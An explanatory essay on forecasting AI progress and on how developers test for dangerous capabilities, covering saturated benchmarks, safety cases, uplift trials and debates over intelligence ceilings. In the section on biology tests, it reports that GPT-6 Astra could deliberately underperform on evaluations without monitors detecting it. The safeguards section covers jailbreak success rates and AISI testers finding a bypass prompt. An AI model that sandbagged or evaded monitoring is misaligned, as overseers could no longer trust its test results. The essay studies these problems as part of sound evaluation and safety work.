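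Recording a test's limit as the result for every model that exceeds it can make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. Suppose five models, released four months apart, have true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, but the test can't measure above 16. The recorded values are 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16, and a straight line through their logarithms gives a doubling time of eight months instead of four. Leaving out the models that exceed the limit can also bias the estimate, because near the limit it discards models that did better than the trend and keeps those that did worse.

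The correct method is to calculate how likely a result above the limit would be under each possible trend. If measurements are typically wrong by a factor of two, a result above 16 hours has only a 2% chance under a trend that predicts 4 hours, a 98% chance under one that predicts 64 hours, and an almost 100% chance under one that predicts 1,000 hours. The censored score is therefore strong evidence against slow trends, but it hardly distinguishes a fast trend from a much faster one.

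METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. By April, Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact. Other people have since given very different estimates. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) counts eight doublings between GPT-4 and the point where "the benchmark ran out", and mentions studies that suggest 17 weeks or more, which at 40 hours a week is about 20 times Todd's figure.

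### Growth with and without a ceiling

Even precise early data can't show whether growth will level off. Write E for a quantity that grows exponentially and K for a ceiling. The logistic curve that starts out the same but approaches the ceiling is

L = E / (1 + E/K)

| Exponential curve, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic curve, as a share of the ceiling | How far the logistic curve is below the exponential |
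|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 400% | 80% | 80% |

If the ceiling on time horizons were 160 hours, the two curves would now be at about 16 and 14.5 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview easily includes both. With a doubling time of four months, the curves would reach 128 and 71 hours in a year, and an interval as wide as today's would still include both.

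Marcus compares naive extrapolation to predicting a trillion-pound baby. A baby that weighs 8 pounds at birth and doubles its weight every five months would reach a trillion pounds at fifteen. Nobody makes this mistake about babies because everyone has seen adults. AI forecasters have no finished example, so they can't rule out either curve this way. The time horizon might not have a ceiling, since if a system could do every task, its time horizon would be infinite.

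In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), Joel Becker of METR treats a straight line on a logarithmic chart as a sensible default because such lines have persisted while models grew enormously. He thinks slower growth in computing could flatten the line and another invention as important as the transformer could steepen it. Extending the line is a reasonable way to start a forecast for the next few months, but it does not show when the line will bend.

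### Which doubling time?

Forecasters who agree to fit a straight line still have to choose which data to fit it to. The table shows the doubling times that METR reported in January 2026 for three windows of data, and what each implies for a model that starts with a horizon of 16 hours.

| Data | Doubling time | Horizon after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 111 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 290 hours |
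| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1,140 hours |

The slowest trend gives a forecast of nearly three weeks of working time, and the fastest gives more than half a year. If the starting value could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, the range widens to 59–3,900 hours, or from a week and a half to almost two years of working time.

The long window contains more models, but it averages together the periods before and after reasoning models were introduced in 2024. The short window leaves out the older, slower period but relies on fewer models, including the poorly measured recent ones. A forecaster who picks the short window is assuming that whatever changed in 2024 will continue, which the data can't confirm. The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes forecasts of advanced AI, shortened its estimate in April from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The new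 estimate is close to METR's middle window.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI could automate AI research within about two years. The group's model originally used the time horizon to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one of the AI Futures model's 33 parameters could move that date from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, which current data can hardly show.

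In August 2026, the AI Futures Project conceded that it is unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It gave most weight to another measure, uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. In a simplified version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. If U is the present uplift, U* the uplift at which the automated coder arrives and d the doubling time, the wait is

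d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. If the present uplift is 1.04, which he considered close to the lowest plausible value, the wait is 44 months, until the spring of 2030. Uplift has no ceiling at which the measure stops working, but even its present value is uncertain, partly because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

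A third method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and the group admitted that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

Three months later the forecasts moved sharply. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even its most aggressive forecaster's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would do better using only AI researchers than using the world's best human researchers without AI.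 The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
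| Keep only the full model's simulations that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic. The last method also keeps only the simulations in which the event occurred, although the model gave that event less than a 4% chance. This assumes that the model is sound and that something unlikely happened, but the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later.

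Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind the change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's study, saying they could help competitors. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be much less surprising than the central estimate.

Other forecasters who accept the study draw weaker conclusions from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks much of the reaction comes from people belatedly believing what the companies were already reporting. Lifland's median had been about 2030. A forecast that can move three years in three months is still useful for planning, mainly as a warning to prepare for a wide range of dates.

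### Horizons on real work

Naam thinks forecasters should now rely on records of real work inside AI companies. By his figures, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that METR's tests and the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would predict task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He argues that this gap is growing.

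Much of the difference in level comes from how well people know the code. In METR's original study, outside contractors, who didn't know the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on the same tasks. The contractors' times resemble the ones METR uses to set task lengths, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own projects well. That leaves a factor of roughly two to eight unexplained. Even the whole gap, a factor of 33, is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by less than two years if horizons double every four months. Naam accepts this arithmetic, so his case depends mostly on the claim that real horizons are growing more slowly.

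Google has published data for only one period, so the evidence about growth comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI gives success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. Treating these as three- and six-hour tasks in METR's formula gives rough horizons for both months.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
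| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 141 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon barely grew. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By OpenAI's measure, its models have gained 16.4 points a year, which should have multiplied the 80% horizon by nearly four over these seven months. So Naam is right that real work at the 80% level lags far behind the extrapolation, but his charts would look much less discouraging at 50%. The implied 80% horizons are also less certain, because estimating them means extending the formula to tasks much shorter than those in the two groups.

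The two horizons may have separated because agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25% of attempts at writing the code that serves models to users. If more than a fifth of tasks are of kinds that agents nearly always fail, overall success can't reach 80% at any task length, however good the agents become at everything else. The 80% horizon would then depend more on the kinds of work agents do worst than on how long they can keep working.

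Staff may also have given agents different work as the models improved, a caution from OpenAI relayed in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. For example, agents might by October succeed on 60% of the kind of task they received in March. If 40% of their work were now of a harder kind, on which they succeeded 25% of the time, their overall success rate would be 46%, hiding much of the improvement. The overall rate could instead overstate the improvement if staff learned to avoid giving agents the tasks they fail. OpenAI could settle this by testing new models on a fixed sample of March's tasks.

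Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, read OpenAI's earlier data as roughly flat in September. The November data, for which OpenAI revised its method, show clear growth. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart against a critic who inferred very short timelines from benchmark trends. The chart is a good answer to that inference but a weaker one to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, which relies mainly on the measured pace of progress at Anthropic rather than on time horizons.

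### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) to give probabilities for scores on three benchmarks and for a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. AI systems achieved a gold-medal result in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%.

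The four forecasting failures are not independent, because the questions covered the same technology in the same few years and one surprise about language models could explain them all. An earlier set of forecasts also included one that was too high. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict results a year ahead. Their forecast for a set of competition mathematics problems was too low, at 12.7% when the best model reached 50.3%. Their forecast for recognising deliberately altered images was too high, at 70.4% when the best result was 66.6%. Raising forecasts by a fixed amount to correct for pessimism would have made the image forecast worse.

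*AI 2027* was too optimistic about several benchmarks. In August 2025, commenters in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, an online discussion, compared the scenario with GPT-5's results. The model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while one of the scenario's curves reached four hours by the end of the year. One commenter called this strong evidence against the curve, but Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. Another commenter noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 75%, while the scenario had forecast 85% for that month. OpenAI's later audit implied that no model could fairly score much above 84% on that test, so even a perfect programmer would have fallen short of the forecast.

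The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The group was evaluating its own forecast, and it had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the evaluation. It acknowledged clear misses. The Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

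By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. These verdicts can all be correct because each refers to a different quantity. Anyone grading such a forecast has to decide first which of its quantities matter, preferably before seeing the results.

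Sometimes a test stops giving precise results before a forecast based on it is due. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she sensibly judged this forecast much too conservative after seeing the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. But a later result of "at least 16 hours" can't show whether the horizon is below 24 hours or above 40, so it can't be used to check her forecast.

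### Questions that outlive their tests

A forecaster can avoid part of Cotra's difficulty by asking whether the horizon exceeds a threshold the test can measure. A result of "at least 16 hours" is good evidence that the horizon exceeds 4 hours, though it is not enough to determine how long the horizon is.

Forecasters can still predict whether AI will solve a specific unsolved problem, because this doesn't require a scale of capability. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic has shortened the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A forecast that AI would help to prove it by the end of 2026 would have a clear answer once others had checked the proof. But such a result comes with little warning and reveals little about when AI will solve the next problem.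 The best forecasts of this kind predict how many problems on a long list AI will solve, since one lucky success then has less influence.

Forecasters can also predict outcomes outside any test, such as an AI company's revenue, the number of serious incidents or the share of delegated tasks that staff accept. These outcomes don't saturate the way an exam does, and they are often what people wanted to know. They also depend on more than capability. The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index, but a price war or a new law could break that relation without any change in the models.

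Comparisons between developers can still be reliable when absolute capability levels are uncertain, because an error that shifts all the scores equally doesn't change the lag between developers. *AI 2027* described Chinese models as about six months behind the best American ones in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project cites an analysis that found a lag of about seven months.

According to Zvi, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and called on others to do the same, as a way to monitor the pace of progress. Measuring perplexity requires neither tasks nor an answer key. But perplexity is another way of expressing the loss in the scaling laws, so it is just as weakly linked to what a model can do. Companies would also have to use the same hidden texts for a fair comparison.

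## Can anyone still show that a model cannot do something?

A forecaster can make some use of a lower bound like "at least 16 hours", but a developer who argues that a model is safe to release because it is too weak to do serious harm needs an upper bound. Developers used to get one by showing that the model failed a test any dangerous model would pass, but in 2026 the strongest models began to pass these tests.

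### The rule-out argument

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for an AI system, following developers' existing safety policies. The central claim of this safety case is that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

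*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through such an argument, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer starts with the easiest way a model could enable serious harm, such as helping a non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, because a model that can't manage the easiest case is unlikely to manage a harder one. The developer then chooses proxy tasks for the real attack. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Finally, testers show that the model can't bring a non-expert up to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity.

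Write D for the dangerous act and P for the proxy task:

1. Any model that could do D could also do P.
2. This model cannot do P.
3. Therefore this model cannot do D.

If a model cannot do a task P that a harder task depends on, it cannot do the harder task, just as someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. Showing that the model cannot do P takes more than a low score. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires that the model fail even after training on the tasks, that such training reliably bring out any ability the model has, and that the model stay incapable for as long as people use it. The testers must also be about as good as the users at thinking of harmful strategies.

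If the model passes, the argument fails, but the pass doesn't show that the model is capable of D. A person who can easily swim one length of a pool may still be unable to swim the Channel. Developers choose easy proxies so that failure is strong evidence of safety, but harmless models often pass easy tests too, so passing is only weak evidence of danger. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and suppose dangerous models pass the test 95% of the time and harmless ones 80%. A failure lowers that chance to about 3%, but a pass raises it only to about 12%.

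A harder proxy task can rule out danger for longer, because models take longer to pass it. But if the proxy is harder than the dangerous task, a dangerous model might fail it too, so failing it doesn't show that a model is safe. A well-chosen proxy therefore stops ruling out danger before models become dangerous, and nobody knows how long before.

### Claude Opus 4.6

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic fears that such models could speed up AI development until its methods of assessing risk no longer work. It had used a set of difficult research tasks as a proxy for this ability. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the model passed the marks set for most of them. One task was to make a program run faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold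 speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness, more than twice its result with the usual one. Anthropic concluded that these tests were no longer useful for showing that a model is below the threshold.

On an easier test, the model solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, just short of the pass mark of 22.5. Taken at face value, this result would mean that the model had not reached even a lower threshold for ordinary software engineering. Anthropic did not rely on the result, and the faults OpenAI found in the benchmark's hardest tasks suggest that Anthropic was right not to.

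The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its tools and harness. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as none out of 16.

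METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which draws on unpublished material, found that one of the five had never directly given the revised answer. The lowest available answer was also "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each saw a 40% chance would all have chosen it. METR adds that the survey's title and opening revealed its purpose to staff, and that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result towards low risk. Because the sample is small, even 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" from randomly chosen staff would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of all staff disagreeing.

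Anthropic admitted that it was in a "gray zone" where it could not tell how far the model was from the threshold. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, to meet the standard its policy sets for models that have crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response to weak evidence, and it made the survey's result less important.

Anthropic still had a biology test that Opus 4.6 failed. It asked scientists with doctoral-level training to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and those who used the model made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had recently lowered the threshold for a warning from an average of 4.5 errors to 1.8, but the scientists made too many errors to trigger a warning under either threshold. The change matters more for later models, because an average of three errors would have triggered a warning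 under the old threshold but does not under the new one.

### GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level of cybersecurity ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

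That was a statement about the evidence, and OpenAI had not yet found that Astra had the ability. Even so, the company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

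Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained full control.

A working attack on a well-defended system is direct evidence that a model has the ability, whereas a perfect benchmark score had shown only that the benchmark was too easy. Whether the model met the definition was still partly a matter of judgement, because the definition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. Still, it would be unreasonable to treat a model that had broken into both as harmless just because it had not yet broken into several more.

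### Biology tests that Astra still fails

The rule-out argument still works in some cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses it to conclude that Astra has not reached the Critical level in biology, where a model could either help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or do all the engineering itself. On four tests, models predict the results of laboratory experiments.

| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | Mark for concern |
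|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The last three tests are new and use unpublished data, which protects them from memorised answers. Nobody had to write hard questions or time experts on them, because the answers came from the experiments. This may be the easiest way to make tests that advanced models fail.

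The marks are much less certain. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and it based the three new ones partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Errors in the laboratory data could also make a mark impossible to reach. If two runs of the same experiment correlated at only 0.3, even a perfect model would score no more than about 0.55 against the results, so failing to reach 0.6 would not show that a model was harmless. Evaluators can check for this by repeating some of the measurements.

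A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert mark of 80%. It refused or only partly answered 16 of them, and counting those as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure when it assesses danger. Partly for this reason, it treats Astra as a precaution as having reached High, the level below Critical.

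On a protein test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra scored zero and the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Each question had five choices and one correct answer, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Astra's zero is therefore more likely to reflect how it approached the task than what it knew about proteins.

Models may also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. If dangerous models failed a test on purpose as often as harmless models failed it because they lacked the ability, failing would no longer be evidence of safety.

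### What could replace a failed test?

Developers who can no longer rely on failed tests have several substitutes, all slower, more expensive or less independent than a good benchmark.

| Substitute | Speed | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices | Months | High | Good, if outsiders run it |
| Survey of the developer's staff | Days | Low | Poor |
| Outside review with internal access | Weeks | Moderate | Partial, because the developer controls access |
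| Relying on safeguards | Continuous | High | Good only if outsiders can test the final version |

**Trials of human uplift** measure how much more people can do with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that mimic the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

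Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but it could not rule out that AI made success two and a half times as likely. People with AI did get further through most of the steps. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

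The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 700 novices. The actual trial already took some 23,000 hours of participants' time, or about $450,000 in wages at an assumed $20 an hour.

The models in the trial came from companies whose systems had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. This is good evidence that a high score on a proxy test doesn't prove a model is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that current models are safe, because the models dated from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues published the result in February 2026, the month Opus 4.6 came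 out, and they warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic's trial with scientists took only days, because the participants wrote protocols and did no laboratory work. Trials like that can keep up with new model releases, but they can't show whether anyone could carry out the protocols.

**Surveys** are fast enough to inform every release, and their worst faults are easy to fix. METR recommends using a larger sample and neutral wording, and letting respondents answer with any percentage. Developers could also publish the original answers alongside any later revisions. But employees would still be judging their own company's product, and METR's earlier research suggests that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

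**Outside reviewers** can see evidence that a company will not publish. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use is not available before a release. The review began in March and finished in late April, and it did not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

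**A safety case based on safeguards** is an argument that, although the model is capable of harm, other measures will prevent it. OpenAI released Astra on this basis. The model refuses many harmful requests, other programs monitor what users ask and what the model does, and only approved users get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would get past the refusals at least once 59% of the time, so the safety case depends heavily on the monitoring.

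This approach replaces a claim about what the model can't do with a claim about what attackers can't do, which is also hard to prove by testing. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that AISI testers took six hours to find a prompt that got past the safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version before release.

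One advantage of safeguards over a rule-out argument is that a company can repair them after it discovers an attack, whereas it can't make a released model less capable after discovering that a test missed something. The company can make such repairs only while it controls access to the model. As Goemans and colleagues point out, nobody can effectively recall a model once its files are public.

### Will any test still work in 2027?

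In April 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, predicted that if progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. Models were outgrowing very hard benchmarks within about a year, and each replacement cost more to build. Models might outgrow a new benchmark before it was finished.

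One objection is that evaluators can build harder tests if someone pays for them. The researcher accepted this but thought the tests would keep getting more expensive, just as it costs more to time people on longer tasks. Readers suggested using unsolved research problems as tests, or trying models on real work that needs doing anyway.

Harder tests can help show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but only if any model with that ability would pass them. A model that fails to prove a famous conjecture may still be able to attack a hospital's computers, so its failure doesn't rule out cyberattacks. Evaluators need tasks that current models fail but any dangerous model would pass, and fewer of these remain as models approach a dangerous ability. Evaluators can spend money searching for the remaining tasks, but once a model has the ability, there are none to find.

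The prediction has therefore already come true for Astra in cybersecurity, in the sense that no sound test could now rule out the ability. The prediction looks weaker in biology. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the score for predicting protein function rose from 0.30 to 0.40, while the scores for viral shells and coronaviruses hardly changed. If the best models of mid-2027 still fall well short on these tests, and the scores are sound, the prediction will be wrong for at least one dangerous ability.

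## Does the lack of a measured ceiling support claims of near-unbounded capability?

A developer who can't rule out a dangerous ability is wise to act as if the model may have it. Some people go further and treat the missing upper bound as evidence that AI capability has almost no bound. They tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- AI can exceed humans at some tasks.
- AI can exceed humans by a wide margin in most fields.
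- AI capability has almost no bound.

The lack of a measured ceiling supports none of these claims. A ten-year-old who gets full marks in every school test has no measured ceiling either, but nobody concludes that she knows more than her teachers. We know AI can exceed people because it has done things no person had managed, such as disproving a 1931 conjecture of Erdős.

Being far ahead in one field doesn't imply being far ahead in most. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Today's models are much more general, but their abilities are still uneven. In one issue of his newsletter, Zvi reports an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also says that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing.

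A system can outperform people by a wide margin and still be bounded. A program that plays draughts perfectly is far better than most people, but it can never do better than a draw against an equally good opponent. Since physics and mathematics set limits, "almost no bound" can only mean that the limits are too far above human ability to matter in practice, and anyone who claims this should specify the tasks it applies to.

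The lack of a measured ceiling does not support claims of near-unbounded capability, because a distant ceiling and a fairly near one produce the same test result. METR's task suite is not reliable beyond 16 hours. A model limited to 100-hour tasks and a model with no limit would both exceed that range.

### Why people may be far below the maximum

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, contains the classic argument for expecting AI to go far beyond us. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The argument starts from a machine that is already far ahead of people, so it can't show that anyone will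 build one. It also assumes that each machine improves on the last by enough to keep the process going.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that hardware leaves room for machines to surpass the human level. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip goes through billions of cycles. A computer can also fill a warehouse, since it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. But a machine with parts ten million times faster does not necessarily think ten million times faster. Bostrom's point about copying is harder to dispute. A company that has trained one model can run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas each new surgeon needs many years of training.

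Evolution gives no reason to expect human intelligence to be near the maximum possible. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, whether or not they could prove theorems. It also limited brain size in ways that don't apply to computers, because the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Bostrom argues that we were probably the first species clever enough to start a technological civilisation, and that the first species to pass that threshold is likely to be only just above it.

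Evolution does sometimes reach a limit, though. Some enzymes work about as fast as molecules can diffuse towards them. Even if the human brain is not the best possible one, we don't know how much better a mind could be, or how much that would help with a given task.

The board game Go gives one measurement of how far a whole tradition of experts can fall short of what is possible. People had studied the game for more than two thousand years when, in 2018, the program Fine Art beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, after giving him a two-stone head start. But a Go program can practise against itself millions of times and always learns who won, which is not possible in medicine or diplomacy.

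### Why more intelligence might achieve less than expected

François Chollet disputed Good's argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He thinks that what a person achieves depends largely on language, books, tools and other people. Humans with brains like ours lived for many thousands of years before anyone invented writing, and few of the millions of people with very high IQs make great discoveries. Chollet also points out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers. Yet in his view, scientific progress has been roughly steady, even though the resources that go into science have grown exponentially.

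Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of an intelligence explosion, published a reply the same year. A chimpanzee raised among people has much the same surroundings as a human child but never learns physics, so the brain must matter a great deal. People's IQs may predict their achievements poorly because human brains are so alike. AI systems also start with much of what civilisation has written down, and many copies working together could form a society of their own. The comparison with science has another weakness, because discoveries gave scientists better tools but did not change their brains.

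The physicist David Deutsch denies that any machine could understand something that people can't. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. He models this on the universal computer, which can do whatever any other computer does, given enough time and memory. He thinks explanation has a similar threshold and that people have crossed it. If so, a machine could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can extend both by using computers. Deutsch therefore believes that knowledge has no bound for either machines or people.

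Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory alone could put an AI far ahead of people. A mind that worked exactly like ours but 10,000 times faster would do a century of thinking in less than four days. For example, a mathematician checking the Riemann proof at one line of Lean a minute, eight hours a day, would need 99 years without a day off to read the original 17.4 million lines. The shortened version of 76,000 lines would take her about five months. Deutsch can answer that people can look for a shorter explanation instead of reading every line, but in this case Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof.

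Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between these in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as an economist might ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker, which may be very little if the farm has no spare land. Amodei lists five things that could limit even a very intelligent system: experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, people and their laws restrict what it can do, and the laws of physics can't be changed. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

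Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of experiments and trials. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would save only two of those ten years. But better thinking can also change which experiments are worth doing. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a machine that could identify the successful ones in advance would produce up to ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials. A machine could do this only if the existing data contain the necessary information. Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many obstacles over time, but not the laws of physics.

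### Two predictions about persuasion and forecasting

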